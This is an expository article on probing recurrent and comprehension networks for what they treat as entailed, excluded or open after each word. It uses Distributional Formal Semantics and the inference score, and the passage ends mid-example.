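# Word-by-word probing of what recurrent language models treat as entailed or excluded

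## Recurrent networks, entailment and probes

A recurrent language model is a neural network that reads text one word at a time and, after each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. Because it keeps no copy of the text, earlier words can affect later predictions only through the hidden state, a fixed-size set of numbers that the network recomputes at every word. Researchers can record the hidden state after any word and try to work out from it which propositions the network treats as settled true, settled false or open at that point.

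Suppose the sentence "Mike ordered cola" comes from a small language in which "ordered" always precedes the name of a drink. After "Mike", a reader can conclude almost nothing. After "Mike ordered", the reader knows that Mike ordered something, but not what. The word "cola" identifies the drink and, if nobody in this world orders two drinks, also rules out water, even though "water" isn't in the sentence. The reader still doesn't know whether Mike paid. People interpret language in roughly this way, at least word by word, and *Exploring Semantic Incrementality with Dynamic Syntax and Vector Space Semantics* (Sadrzadeh, Purver and colleagues, 2018) treats that as a basic requirement for any model of how meaning builds up in dialogue. It is much less obvious that a network whose only task is to predict words does anything similar.

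### Situations, entailment and exclusion

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "Mike ordered cola". A situation assigns true or false to every proposition under study. Logicians call a situation a model or a possible world.

Four propositions about Mike allow sixteen combinations of true and false, but the rules of a world remove most of them. Suppose that the bar sells only cola and water, that Mike orders at most one drink, that nobody pays without ordering, and that the bar runs a tab for cola but sells water only for cash. Four situations remain:

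| Situation | Mike ordered something | Mike ordered cola | Mike ordered water | Mike paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | true | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | true | true |
| 4 | false | false | false | false |

The part of a sentence read so far, the prefix, is compatible with some of these situations and rules out the others. It entails any proposition that is true in every situation still possible, and excludes any proposition that is true in none of them. *Distributional formal semantics* (Venhuizen, Hendriks and colleagues, 2022) defines entailment between complete propositions the same way. There, p entails q if every situation that makes p true also makes q true, and p entails the negation of q if no situation makes both true. For an unfinished sentence, we must also specify which situations it allows, and the natural choice is all those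 that some continuation could describe. What a prefix entails therefore depends on the language as well as on the world. In ordinary English, "Mike ordered" could continue with "nothing", so those two words would not entail that he ordered anything.

In the small language, "Mike" is compatible with all four situations, so it neither entails nor excludes any of the four propositions. "Mike ordered" rules out situation 4. It entails "Mike ordered something", but the other three propositions are still open because each is true in some of the remaining situations and false in others. Adding "cola" rules out situation 3, so the sentence now entails that Mike ordered cola and excludes that he ordered water. "Mike paid" is still open because it is true in situation 1 and false in situation 2. If the last word had been "water", only situation 3 would have remained, and the sentence would have entailed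 that Mike paid even though it doesn't mention payment.

An open proposition can still become more or less likely. If the four situations are equally probable, the chance that Mike paid is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after "ordered" and 1/2 again after "cola". The rise to 2/3 is an expectation, a raised probability for something the prefix has not settled. A semantic commitment is stronger: it is a proposition that the network's state treats as entailed or as excluded at a given word. (A number called the inference score, which runs from -1 for excluded to +1 for entailed, places both on one scale.)

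Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, apply the same three-way division to longer texts, sentence by sentence. If a chest contains only an old key, then it is true that the chest contains the key, false that it contains the apple, and undetermined whether anyone has eaten the apple. Their experiments use BART and T5, which are transformers rather than recurrent models, but the definitions carry over. Unlike the cola sentence, one of their examples reports a change. When you pick up the key, the chest becomes empty, and the claim that it contains the key goes from settled true to settled false, even though the earlier commitment was correct. When a text reports changes, a reading at a given word therefore has to match the state of the world at that word, which can mean dropping earlier conclusions.

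### How a recurrent network carries the past

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, write the general update as

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is a vector representing the word at position $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state after the previous word, and $f$ is a nonlinear function with learned weights that are the same at every position. For "Mike ordered cola", the network computes $h_1$ from a starting state and "Mike", $h_2$ from $h_1$ and "ordered", and $h_3$ from $h_2$ and "cola". At the third step, the network has access to "Mike" only through what $h_2$ preserves of it. If two prefixes led to exactly the same hidden state, the network would treat any continuation of them identically. A conclusion from the prefix can therefore affect a later output only if the state already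 contains it or the network can derive it from the state.

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, use self-attention, which lets the computation at each position retrieve information from earlier positions. They can therefore put off gathering information until it is needed. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports something close to this in Llama-3.1-70B. In a task where successive phrases describe operations on boxes, the activations at the end of the text did not hold the overall state of the boxes, and the model gathered the facts about a particular box only after the phrase that asked about it. A recurrent network can't go back to earlier words in this way, so it is better suited to studying what has been settled by the time it reaches a given word.

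The simplest version of the design comes from Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, and people call it the simple recurrent network, SRN or Elman network. A layer of "context units" holds a copy of the previous hidden activations and feeds them back in together with the next word. In a common notation the update is

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

where the matrix $W$ weights the incoming word, $U$ weights the previous state, $b$ is a constant, and $\tanh$ squeezes each result into the range from -1 to 1. Elman trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 two- and three-word sentences ("woman smash plate"), built from a vocabulary of 29 words. Each word was a vector with a single 1 in a position of its own, so the input gave no hint of word class or meaning. After six passes through the stream Elman froze the weights, ran the text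 through once more, saved the hidden state at every word and averaged the states for each vocabulary item. A cluster analysis of the averages separated nouns from verbs, and within the nouns it separated animates from inanimates.

That was an early analysis of hidden states, and it followed the same basic steps as later ones, which train a network, freeze it, record its states and analyse them. But the averages describe words rather than sentences. They also mix the effect of a word with the effects of the words that usually precede it, a possible statistical artifact that Elman acknowledges in a footnote. Finding out what the network treats as entailed or excluded after a particular prefix requires analysing the states separately instead of averaging them.

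### What gates add

An SRN overwrites its whole state at every word, so anything established at the second word has to survive being multiplied by the weights and squashed again at every later word. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996) explains why learning to preserve it is also hard. Training sends an error signal backwards from a bad prediction to the earlier steps that contributed to it. At each step back, the signal is multiplied by a factor, and with the logistic units common at the time, this factor is below 1 whenever the weight is smaller than 4 in absolute value. With a factor of 0.5, about a thousandth of the signal is left after ten steps, so the network learns very little from a connection between distant words.

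Their remedy, the long short-term memory or LSTM, adds a memory cell that feeds back into itself with a weight of exactly 1, so that the error can travel back through it without shrinking. Gates control access to the cell. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and the previous state and then uses as a multiplier. The original design had an input gate and an output gate, and the later version that Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, describe also has a forget gate:

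$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory $c_{t-1}$ stays, and the input gate $i_t$ controls how much new content $\tilde{c}_t$ enters. The output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the updated memory $c_t$ the rest of the network receives as $h_t$. An LSTM passes on both $c_t$ and $h_t$, and both belong to its hidden state in the broad sense. The output gate can block information that the memory cell still holds, so reading only $h_t$ may miss it.

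The gated recurrent unit or GRU, which Cho and colleagues introduced, does without the separate memory:

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\, h_{t-1} + z_t\, \tilde{h}_t$$

The update gate $z_t$ mixes the old value with a candidate $\tilde{h}_t$, and the reset gate sets how much of the old state enters the candidate. (Cho and colleagues swap $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$, so check the convention before comparing gate values across papers.) If a unit's old value is 0.8 and its candidate is -0.2, the unit moves only to 0.70 when $z_t = 0.1$, but drops to -0.10 when $z_t = 0.9$. The update gate sets both how much of the old value stays and how much of the candidate enters, whereas the LSTM has an independent gate for each. *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) lists this as one of four differences between the GRU and the LSTM.

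Gates help a lot on some tasks. Cho and colleagues got no meaningful result in translation with ungated tanh units. Chung and colleagues compared plain tanh, GRU and LSTM networks of equal size on music and raw speech. The music scores were close, but on one speech dataset the average test loss was 6.44 for the plain network, 3.59 for the GRU and 2.70 for the LSTM. Neither gated design was better overall. Gates matter for word-by-word readings because they let the network keep a settled proposition unchanged while it reads words that have no bearing on it.

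By the early 2020s most applications had moved to transformers (Abzianidze, Bylinina and Paperno, *Semantics and deep learning*, 2023). Mamba and RWKV, two families of language models described in 2023 papers, revived the recurrent design at a much larger scale. Like earlier recurrent networks, they carry information about the preceding words in a fixed-size state, so one can also ask what they treat as entailed or excluded after each word.

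### Two kinds of training

In a recurrent language model, an output layer turns the state $h_t$ into a probability for each word in the vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the word that actually came next, without any labels for what the sentences mean.

A comprehension network uses the same kind of update but outputs a representation of the sentence's meaning. Venhuizen and colleagues built one as an Elman network with 30 input units, 120 hidden units and 150 output units, where each output unit stands for one situation in a small world of bars, restaurants and orders. Their language has 278 utterances. At every word, training pushed the output towards the meaning of the complete utterance. Many utterances begin with the same word, so no single output after that word can match all their meanings, and the network learns to produce values in between. One can read these values directly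 as degrees of support for each situation.

This makes a comprehension network easy to read, but its output supports narrower conclusions, because the researchers chose the propositions and supplied the correct meaning as a target at each step. If the output commits early to "Mike ordered something", this shows that a recurrent state can carry such a conclusion and that a network can learn it when taught. It is not evidence that training on next-word prediction would produce the same conclusion.

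A commitment would be more surprising in a recurrent language model, because only learning to predict words could have produced it. It is also harder to detect, because the model outputs word probabilities, not truth values. There is also some reason to expect gaps in these commitments. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained an Elman network to predict the next element of strings from a small artificial grammar. They found that its hidden states encoded information about the whole path so far, to the extent that it was relevant to prediction. If texts always continued the same way after "Mike ordered cola" as after "Mike ordered water", a network could lose the difference between the drinks without predicting any worse.

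### Probes and final answers

Researchers usually look for a proposition in a recurrent language model with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a frozen network's activations. To probe for "Mike paid", one would run many sentences through the network, save the hidden state after each word, and label each state "entailed", "excluded" or "open" according to the situations that the prefix allows. One would then train the probe on some of the sentences and test it on the rest. The same method works for quantities. *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models* (2023) took the hidden state of an LSTM language model partway through news articles and trained a linear model to recover the mix of topics that a separate topic model assigned to the words so far. The hidden state accounted for 62% of the variance on held-out data, although the LSTM was never trained to predict topics.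 But a topic is much less specific than a proposition, and a successful probe establishes a correlation but not that the network uses the information. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) stresses this second limit for its own probes of the transformer BERT.

Final-output accuracy, the more familiar measure, is the share of test items that the network answers correctly after the last word. In natural language inference, for instance, a model receives two sentences and labels the second as entailed by the first, contradicting it, or neutral. Given "Mike ordered cola", the right label for "Mike ordered something" is entailment, for "Mike ordered water" contradiction, and for "Mike paid" neutral. A model that labels 870 of 1,000 such pairs correctly has a final-output accuracy of 87%. This figure does not show when or how the model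 arrived at each answer.

Arithmetic makes the difference easy to see. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, compare two procedures for computing a bracketed sum from left to right. The recursive procedure finishes each bracket before it combines the result with what stands outside. The cumulative procedure keeps a running total of the whole expression and adds or subtracts every number as it comes. For 5 - ((2 - 3) + 7) their running values are:

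| After reading | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | last bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 5 | 2 | -1 | 6 | -1 |
| Cumulative | 5 | 3 | 6 | -1 | -1 |

Both procedures end at -1, so final answers can't distinguish them on this item, but after the 3 one holds -1 and the other 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained GRU networks to output the value of such expressions, so these are comprehension networks in the sense used here, with numbers as meanings. They then trained linear probes to recover each procedure's running values from the hidden states of the best network. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the probes' readings correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative procedure's values and at 0.52 with the recursive procedure's.

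Two networks that read "Mike ordered cola" could differ in when they exclude water. One might do so as soon as it reads the last word. The other might store only that the drink was cola and infer "not water" when a later question requires it. Because both could give the same final answer on every test item, the problem is to tell them apart from the hidden state after each word.

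## Scoring every proposition after each word

To find the word at which a network rules out water, we need to score "Mike ordered water" and every other proposition after each word. Distributional Formal Semantics, a framework from computational linguistics, provides these scores. It represents each proposition as a list of ones and zeros that marks the situations in which it is true, so logic and probability become arithmetic on these lists. Venhuizen, Hendriks and colleagues tried it on a small world of restaurant visits in *A Framework for Distributional Formal Semantics* (2019), and Venhuizen and colleagues developed it further in 2022.

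The arithmetic works on any vector that gives a value to each situation. A comprehension network outputs such a vector after each word. For a recurrent language model, a probe must produce the vector from the model's hidden state.

### Sampling the situations

The first step is to choose the propositions. The 2022 world has 51, mostly about four people who may enter a bar or a restaurant, call a server, order and pay. There are $2^{51}$ ways to make them true or false, which is more than two quadrillion. Hard constraints rule out most of these combinations. For example, nobody enters two places, nobody calls the waiter in the bar, and anyone who enters and pays has ordered something. Probabilistic constraints make some of the remaining combinations more common than others, so people usually order food in the restaurant and rarely in the bar.

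Venhuizen and colleagues build each situation one proposition at a time. Their algorithm keeps separate lists of the propositions that are true and false so far, because a proposition missing from the first list may be undecided. It picks an undecided proposition at random and checks whether the hard constraints allow it to be true and whether they allow it to be false. If both are possible, a weighted random draw decides. If only one is possible, the proposition takes that value. If neither is possible, the algorithm discards the situation and starts again.

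Suppose "Mike entered the bar" comes up first. Either value is possible, so it becomes true with the default probability of 0.6. If it does, "Mike entered the restaurant" and "Mike called the waiter" must both be false. "Mike ordered fries" is still possible, but its probability is now only 0.1. Because the constraints interact like this, the proportions in the finished sample can be far from the input probabilities. Mike enters the bar in only 23% of the final situations.

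The full sample has 10,000 situations, too many for a small network to learn to output, so Venhuizen and colleagues reduced it to 150. They drew random subsets of that size and rejected any in which some proposition was never true or some pair of propositions had gained or lost a relation of entailment or exclusion. Over 50 rounds, they kept the subset whose pairwise scores best matched those of the full sample, with a correlation of 0.91.

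A combination of propositions counts as excluded in a meaning space if none of the sampled situations contains it, and the check covers only pairs of propositions. If three propositions are true together in 1% of the 10,000 situations, there is a 22% chance that a random 150 contains no such case. The combination would then be scored as excluded even though the world allows it. Probabilities can shift too, and Venhuizen and colleagues acknowledge slight inferences in the reduced space that don't come from their constraints.

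### Propositions as vectors

Take a world with only ten situations, all equally likely. Mike enters the bar in four of them, the restaurant in another four, and neither in the last two. Each proposition is a vector with ten components, one per situation:

| Proposition | Situations 1–4 | Situations 5–8 | Situations 9–10 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike entered the bar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
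| Mike entered the restaurant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Mike did not enter the bar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Mike entered the bar or the restaurant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. For propositions $a$ and $b$ over $m$ situations, negation, conjunction and probability are

$$(\neg a)_i = 1 - a_i, \qquad (a \wedge b)_i = a_i b_i, \qquad P(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i a_i$$

"$a$ or $b$" means that $a$ and $b$ are not both false, which works out as $a_i + b_i - a_i b_i$. "Someone entered the bar" is a disjunction of this kind over all the people in the world. The conditional probability of $a$ given $b$ is

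$$P(a \mid b) = \frac{P(a \wedge b)}{P(b)} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

The bar and restaurant vectors multiply to 0 in every situation, so if Mike entered the bar, the probability that he entered the restaurant is 0.

The meaning of an unfinished sentence usually can't be written as a proposition made of ones and zeros, and a network's outputs are never exactly 0 or 1. The same operations still apply in fuzzy logic, where components can take any value between 0 and 1, which can be read as the degree to which a meaning holds in a situation. Frank and Haselager (2006), in *Robust Semantic Systematicity and Distributed Representations in a Connectionist Model of*, already used fuzzy logic in a predecessor of the framework, for a world in which two characters, Bob and Jilly, play games. Even single propositions had fractional components in that model, which came from a separate neural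 network that had learned from descriptions of situations.

Under fuzzy conjunction, a meaning conjoined with itself becomes weaker (0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56), and a meaning conjoined with its negation doesn't come out as impossible (0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19). Venhuizen and colleagues deal with the first problem by stipulating that the probability of "$a$ and $a$" equals that of $a$. Neither problem arises when we score an ordinary proposition against a network's output, because the proposition's vector contains only ones and zeros. Its conditional probability and that of its negation therefore always add up to 1.

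### The inference score

The conditional probability of a proposition given the network's output might seem to be all we need, but it doesn't show what the words contributed. In the 2019 world, John orders beer in 81% of situations. If the probability of beer is still 0.81 after some prefix, the prefix has told us nothing new about beer. Venhuizen and colleagues therefore use a score that takes the prior probability into account:

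$$\text{inference}(a,b) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(a \mid b) - P(a)}{1 - P(a)} & \text{if } P(a \mid b) > P(a) \\[2ex] \dfrac{P(a \mid b) - P(a)}{P(a)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the proposition being scored and $b$ is the vector for the words so far. If the words make $a$ more likely, the score is the fraction of the distance to 1 that its probability has covered. If they make $a$ less likely, the score is minus the fraction of the distance to 0 that its probability has covered. At +1, $a$ is true in every situation where $b$ has any weight, so $b$ entails $a$. At -1, $a$ is false in all of them, so $b$ excludes it. At 0, the words have not changed the probability of $a$.

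Philosophers who study how evidence supports hypotheses have a reason for scaling by the remaining distance. *Towards a Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation* explains that the limit of a probability is certainty that the hypothesis is true or that it is false, so one can measure support by how much of the distance to that limit the evidence removes. The simple difference is 0.1 for both a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 and a rise from 0.9 to 1, although only the second reaches certainty. Their inference scores are +0.11 and +1.

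Frank and Haselager used an earlier version with the same denominator in both directions. For vectors of ones and zeros, this amounts to using the upper line of the formula even when the probability falls. An excluded proposition would then score -0.67 if its prior was 0.4, and -4 if its prior was 0.8. That didn't matter much for checking whether a network had understood a sentence, which was their purpose, because they only needed to know that a negative score meant a mistake. But to recognise exclusion, we should give it the same score every time. The two-line formula does this, and it also gives a proposition and its negation scores of equal size and opposite sign.

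### The ideal vector for a prefix

Since the training target at every word is the meaning of the complete sentence, we can work out what a network should ideally output while the ending is still open. Suppose a prefix has several possible completions. Completion $k$ has the meaning vector $v_k$ and accounts for a share $f_k$ of the training sentences that begin with this prefix. The network's output $o$ is the same for all of them, so its average squared error is

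$$E = \sum_k f_k \sum_i (o_i - v_{k,i})^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each component is zero:

$$2\sum_k f_k (o_i - v_{k,i}) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad o_i = \sum_k f_k v_{k,i}$$

The last step holds because the shares add up to 1. The best output is therefore the average of the meanings of all completions, weighted by frequency. Each of its components is the share of completions that are true in the corresponding situation.

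Suppose that in the ten-situation world "Mike entered the" continues with "bar" three times as often as with "restaurant". The ideal output is 0.75 in the four bar situations, 0.25 in the four restaurant situations and 0 in the other two. An output of 1 in the bar situations would be worse, because it gives an average squared error of 0.25 in each, compared with 0.19 for an output of 0.75.

Venhuizen and colleagues predict that a network trained on a perfectly balanced language would approximate the plain average. In practice, outputs depart from this average. A small network may not be able to produce the ideal vector for every prefix, and their training procedure ignores any error smaller than 0.05 on an output unit. If a completion has a share of 1%, ignoring these errors could let the output rise towards 0.05, because the other 99% of sentences don't lower it until it passes that value.

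The ideal vector for "Mike entered the" has components that sum to 4, and 3 of that is on bar situations. The conditional probabilities are therefore 0.75 for the bar and 0.25 for the restaurant. Both had a prior of 0.4, so the scores are

$$\text{bar: } \frac{0.75 - 0.4}{1 - 0.4} = +0.58, \qquad \text{restaurant: } \frac{0.25 - 0.4}{0.4} = -0.375$$

### Commitment and expectation

The restaurant has a clearly negative score, but a quarter of the sentences that begin this way end with it. Both scores are expectations, and the next word can overturn them. What the prefix does settle is that Mike entered one of the two places. "Mike entered the bar or the restaurant" scores +1, and "Mike entered neither" scores -1. The difference becomes clearer if we vary how often the sentence ends with "bar":

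| Share of "bar" endings | Bar | Restaurant | Bar or restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.17 | +0.17 | +1 |
| 60% | +0.33 | 0 | +1 |
| 75% | +0.58 | -0.375 | +1 |
| 99% | +0.98 | -0.975 | +1 |
| 100% | +1 | -1 | +1 |

Frequency changes the scores for the bar and the restaurant but not the score for their disjunction. This holds in general for ideal prefix vectors, because a proposition scores +1 only if the output is 0 in every situation where the proposition is false, and a weighted average is 0 only where all the completions are false. So the set of commitments depends on which completions are possible, however rare, and frequency affects only the scores in between.

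Venhuizen, Crocker and Brouwer (2019), in *Semantic Entropy in Language Comprehension*, compute a vector for each prefix without using frequency, by taking the disjunction of the meanings of all its completions. For "Mike entered the", this vector is 1 in eight situations and 0 in two. It gives the same commitments as the weighted average but scores the bar and the restaurant equally, at +0.17 each. This makes it a useful reference for judging a network's output.

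In their lecture slides *Semantic Theory*, Venhuizen and Brouwer (2022) also distinguish entailments from probabilistic inferences, using a plot of scores for "someone called the waiter she ordered cola". They label the high score for the existence of a waiter as an entailment. They interpret the negative score for the bar as an inference that there is "probably not" a bar in the story, and the positive score for Elli, one of two women in that world, as an inference that she is "probably" the customer.

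### What a score of zero means

When 60% of the endings are "bar", the restaurant scores exactly 0 because two effects cancel. The prefix rules out the two situations in which Mike enters neither place, which alone would raise the probability of the restaurant from 0.4 to 0.5. The preference for "bar" lowers it back to 0.4.

A score of 0 also doesn't show how likely the proposition is. John's beer scores 0 if its probability stays at 0.81, and a very unlikely proposition scores 0 if its probability stays at 0.01. Every prefix entails a proposition that is true in every situation, but that proposition always scores 0 because its probability can't rise. (For a proposition that is true in no situation, the formula divides zero by zero.) A score of +1 therefore identifies only entailments that the words have brought about. Showing what the network treats as true from the start requires reporting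 the conditional probability as well.

Negation gives scores near zero for a different reason. If "Mike didn't enter the" ends with "bar" and "restaurant" equally often, the ideal output is 0.5 in the bar and restaurant situations and 1 in the remaining two. The prefix rules out no situation, because at least one of the two completed sentences is true in each. Entering the bar and entering the restaurant each score only -0.17. Venhuizen and colleagues give the same explanation for why their trained network shows almost no inferences about particular orders after "Will didn't order".

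### Completions that are true in more situations weigh more

It would be natural to read the conditional probability of 0.75 for the bar as the chance that the next word is "bar". In the example the two numbers agree, but only because the bar and the restaurant are true in equally many situations. In general,

$$P(a \mid o) = \frac{\sum_k f_k\, P(a \wedge v_k)}{\sum_k f_k\, P(v_k)}$$

so each completion counts in proportion to its frequency times its probability in the meaning space. Suppose Mike enters the bar in six of the ten situations and the restaurant in two, and the sentence ends equally often with either word. The ideal output is 0.5 in all eight situations. The conditional probability of the bar is then 6/8 = 0.75, just as when "bar" was three times as frequent and the situations were balanced. From this number alone we can't tell whether the preference comes from the language or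 from the world.

For the same reason, detailed continuations affect the scores less than vague ones. "Mike entered the bar he ordered cola" describes fewer situations than "Mike entered the bar", so it has less influence on the scores after "Mike entered the" even if both sentences are equally frequent.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the score's purpose. Venhuizen and colleagues want a model of human comprehension in which linguistic experience and world knowledge both shape expectations, and they deliberately keep the two separate. In real text, however, common events may be mentioned more often because they are common, and weighting by situations would then count their commonness twice. This problem affects only expectations, because frequency and situation counts don't change which propositions an ideal vector scores at +1 or -1, as long as both counts are above zero for every completion.

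### Entropy and surprisal

The output vector also shows how much uncertainty is left about the situation as a whole. Venhuizen and colleagues measure this with entropy, a quantity from information theory. If the situations are all different, we can divide each component by the sum of all components to get a probability $p_i$ for each situation. The entropy is then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

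Entropy is 0 when only one situation is left and highest when all of them are equally likely. In the original ten-situation world, it starts at 3.32 bits. It is 2.81 bits after "Mike entered the" when "bar" is three times as frequent as "restaurant". After either "bar" or "restaurant", it is 2 bits because four equally likely situations remain.

Surprisal measures how unexpected a step from one output to the next is:

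$$S = -\log_2 P(o_t \mid o_{t-1})$$

The surprisal of "bar" is 0.42 bits and that of "restaurant" is 2 bits, but both words reduce entropy by 0.81 bits. Venhuizen and colleagues found that surprisal and entropy reduction were only weakly correlated in a trained comprehension network. The correlation was 0.03 over all the words in their training sentences. It rose to 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variance, when they left out the first word of each sentence.

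Neither number shows which propositions the network treats as entailed or excluded. The entropy is the same after "bar" and after "restaurant", but after one word the network should exclude exactly the propositions it should treat as entailed after the other.

Fuzzy conjunction also causes a problem for surprisal. If the next word leaves the output unchanged, the stipulation about "$a$ and $a$" makes the surprisal 0. If the output changes even slightly, the stipulation no longer applies, and the formula gives about 0.68 bits for the vector after "Mike entered the". A word that adds almost nothing would have a higher surprisal than "bar", which determines where Mike went.

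### When the output is nearly right

So far the vectors have been ideal, but a trained network's outputs are slightly off, and small errors can have a surprisingly large effect on the score. Suppose a sentence is true in 10 of 150 situations, and the network outputs 0.98 for those 10 and 0.02 for the other 140.

A common way to compare an output with its target is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction. Here it is

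$$\frac{10 \times 0.98}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10 \times 0.98^2 + 140 \times 0.02^2}} \approx 0.997$$

By this measure the output is almost perfect. The inference score depends on the conditional probability, which is

$$P(a \mid o) = \frac{10 \times 0.98}{10 \times 0.98 + 140 \times 0.02} = \frac{9.8}{12.6} \approx 0.78$$

With a prior of 10/150, or about 0.07, the score is only 0.76. The two measures differ because cosine similarity squares the components, and the square of 0.02 is so small that even 140 of them hardly affect the result. The inference score adds the components without squaring them, so the 140 small ones contribute 2.8, more than a fifth of the total.

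The training procedure of Venhuizen and colleagues ignores errors of up to 0.05. If every error were that large, the cosine would still be 0.98, but the inference score would fall to about 0.55. This helps explain how their network could average a cosine of 0.99 on complete sentences but an inference score of 0.88.

Cosine similarity is good for checking which possible meaning an output is closest to. The inference score is more relevant to commitments because it registers the weight on situations that the sentence rules out. But errors of a given size lower the score more for specific meanings than for general ones. If the meaning were true in 75 of the 150 situations, the same errors of 0.02 would give a score of 0.96.

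### Where to set the thresholds

Strictly speaking, only scores of exactly +1 and -1 count as entailment and exclusion. The output units in these networks can get close to 0 but never reach it, so no network's scores would meet that standard. Venhuizen and colleagues define entailment as a conditional probability of 1 but also describe their network's strong positive scores as entailments. Some threshold below 1 is therefore necessary, and it has to deal with two kinds of error.

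If 99% of sentences that start with "Mike entered the" end with "bar", the proposition that he entered the restaurant scores -0.975, even though it is still possible. The meaning that is true in 10 of 150 situations scores only +0.76 after a complete sentence that states it. A threshold of ±0.95 would count the restaurant as excluded and miss the real entailment. Lowering the threshold to ±0.75 would catch the entailment but misclassify even more expectations as commitments. A single cutoff therefore can't work for all sentences.

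It helps to work out how high a score can get when the output contains errors. Suppose the network outputs $1 - \varepsilon$ wherever the sentence is true and $\varepsilon$ elsewhere, and let $\bar{o}$ be the average of all output components. For any proposition that the sentence entails, the situations where it is false carry only the background value $\varepsilon$. Its score is then

$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\bar{o}}$$

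and every excluded proposition has the same score with a minus sign. The result doesn't depend on the prior of the proposition, only on the error and on how specific the sentence is. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ it gives the 0.76 and 0.96 from above. One could therefore estimate $\varepsilon$ from complete sentences, whose meanings we know, and set a separate threshold for each sentence just below the highest score it could reach. Real errors won't be this uniform, so this is only a rough guide.

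Adjusting the threshold doesn't help with rare completions. If only 1% of sentences end with "restaurant", the ideal output in restaurant situations is 0.01, which is less than a background error of 0.02. No threshold can then separate a network that keeps a small probability for the restaurant from one that has ruled it out.

The solution is to design the test language to prevent this. If every possible completion has a share of at least 10%, an open restaurant in the ten-situation world would score no lower than -0.75 in an ideal output. After "bar", when the restaurant is excluded, it would score about -0.95 with errors of 0.02. A threshold of -0.9 would separate the two cases.

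## Word-by-word inferences in networks trained to output meanings

In the small language of Venhuizen and colleagues, "Will ordered" has four possible endings and "Mike called the bartender he" has ten. The endings are equally frequent, so each follows its prefix at least 10% of the time, and it should be easy to distinguish endings the network treats as unlikely from those it excludes. We can therefore use their comprehension network to study how a trained network's outputs come to treat meanings as entailed or excluded with each word, including when they do so wrongly.

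### What the network learned

The network learned from 278 utterances about the world described earlier, which has 51 propositions and 150 situations. The grammar uses 30 words to produce 54 affirmative sentences, 54 negated sentences, and 170 utterances that join two sentences without punctuation, such as "Mike entered the bar he ordered water". Fifty of the joined utterances begin with "someone". The 278 utterances have only 270 different meanings. The world has one bar and one restaurant, so "Elli entered a restaurant" means the same as "Elli entered the restaurant", and seven other pairs also share a meaning.

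Suurmeijer (2021), in *Compositionality in Distributional Formal Semantics*, reports that this Elman network has roughly 36,000 weights. It was trained for 10,000 passes through the utterances, with each utterance's complete meaning as the target after every word. After the last word, every output was closer to its own target than to any other, with a mean cosine of 0.99 and a mean inference score of 0.88.

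Venhuizen and colleagues measured these scores on the same 278 utterances they used for training. With more than a hundred weights per utterance, the network could have memorised them, so the scores don't show that it generalises to new sentences. The outputs in the middle of a sentence are more interesting because training provides no separate target for a prefix. The network has to reconcile the different meanings of sentences that begin with the same words.

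The network sometimes has to average over possible meanings even at the end of a sentence. "Mike entered the bar" is a complete sentence, but it also begins five longer ones, in which he orders one of four things or calls the bartender. The ideal output is the average of all six meanings. In a situation where Mike enters the bar and does nothing else, only one of the six is true, so the component for that situation is 1/6. If he also calls the bartender and orders both food and a drink, the component is 4/6.

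Venhuizen and colleagues write that the network doesn't fully commit to "Mike entered the bar" at this point, since more words may follow. Their remark describes the distance between the output and the sentence's own vector. In the sense used here, an ideal output would be fully committed, because all six meanings entail that Mike entered the bar, so the proposition scores +1. The possible continuations only affect how the weight is spread over the situations in which he entered it.

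### "Someone called the waiter she ordered cola"

From the grammar and the rules of the world, we can work out what each part of this utterance should settle:

| Words so far | Settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone called the | Somebody called the waiter or the bartender | Which of the two, and who called |
| … waiter | The waiter exists, and somebody called him | Who called, and whether there is also a bartender |
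| … she | Elli or Nancy called the waiter | Which of them |
| … ordered | The same woman ordered something | What she ordered |
| … cola | She ordered cola | Which woman, and whether there is a restaurant or a bar |

The network's scores follow this closely in the cases Venhuizen and colleagues describe. At "waiter", the score for a waiter existing becomes perfect, and the score for a bartender existing drops. The drop reflects only an expectation, because the rules allow a situation to contain both.

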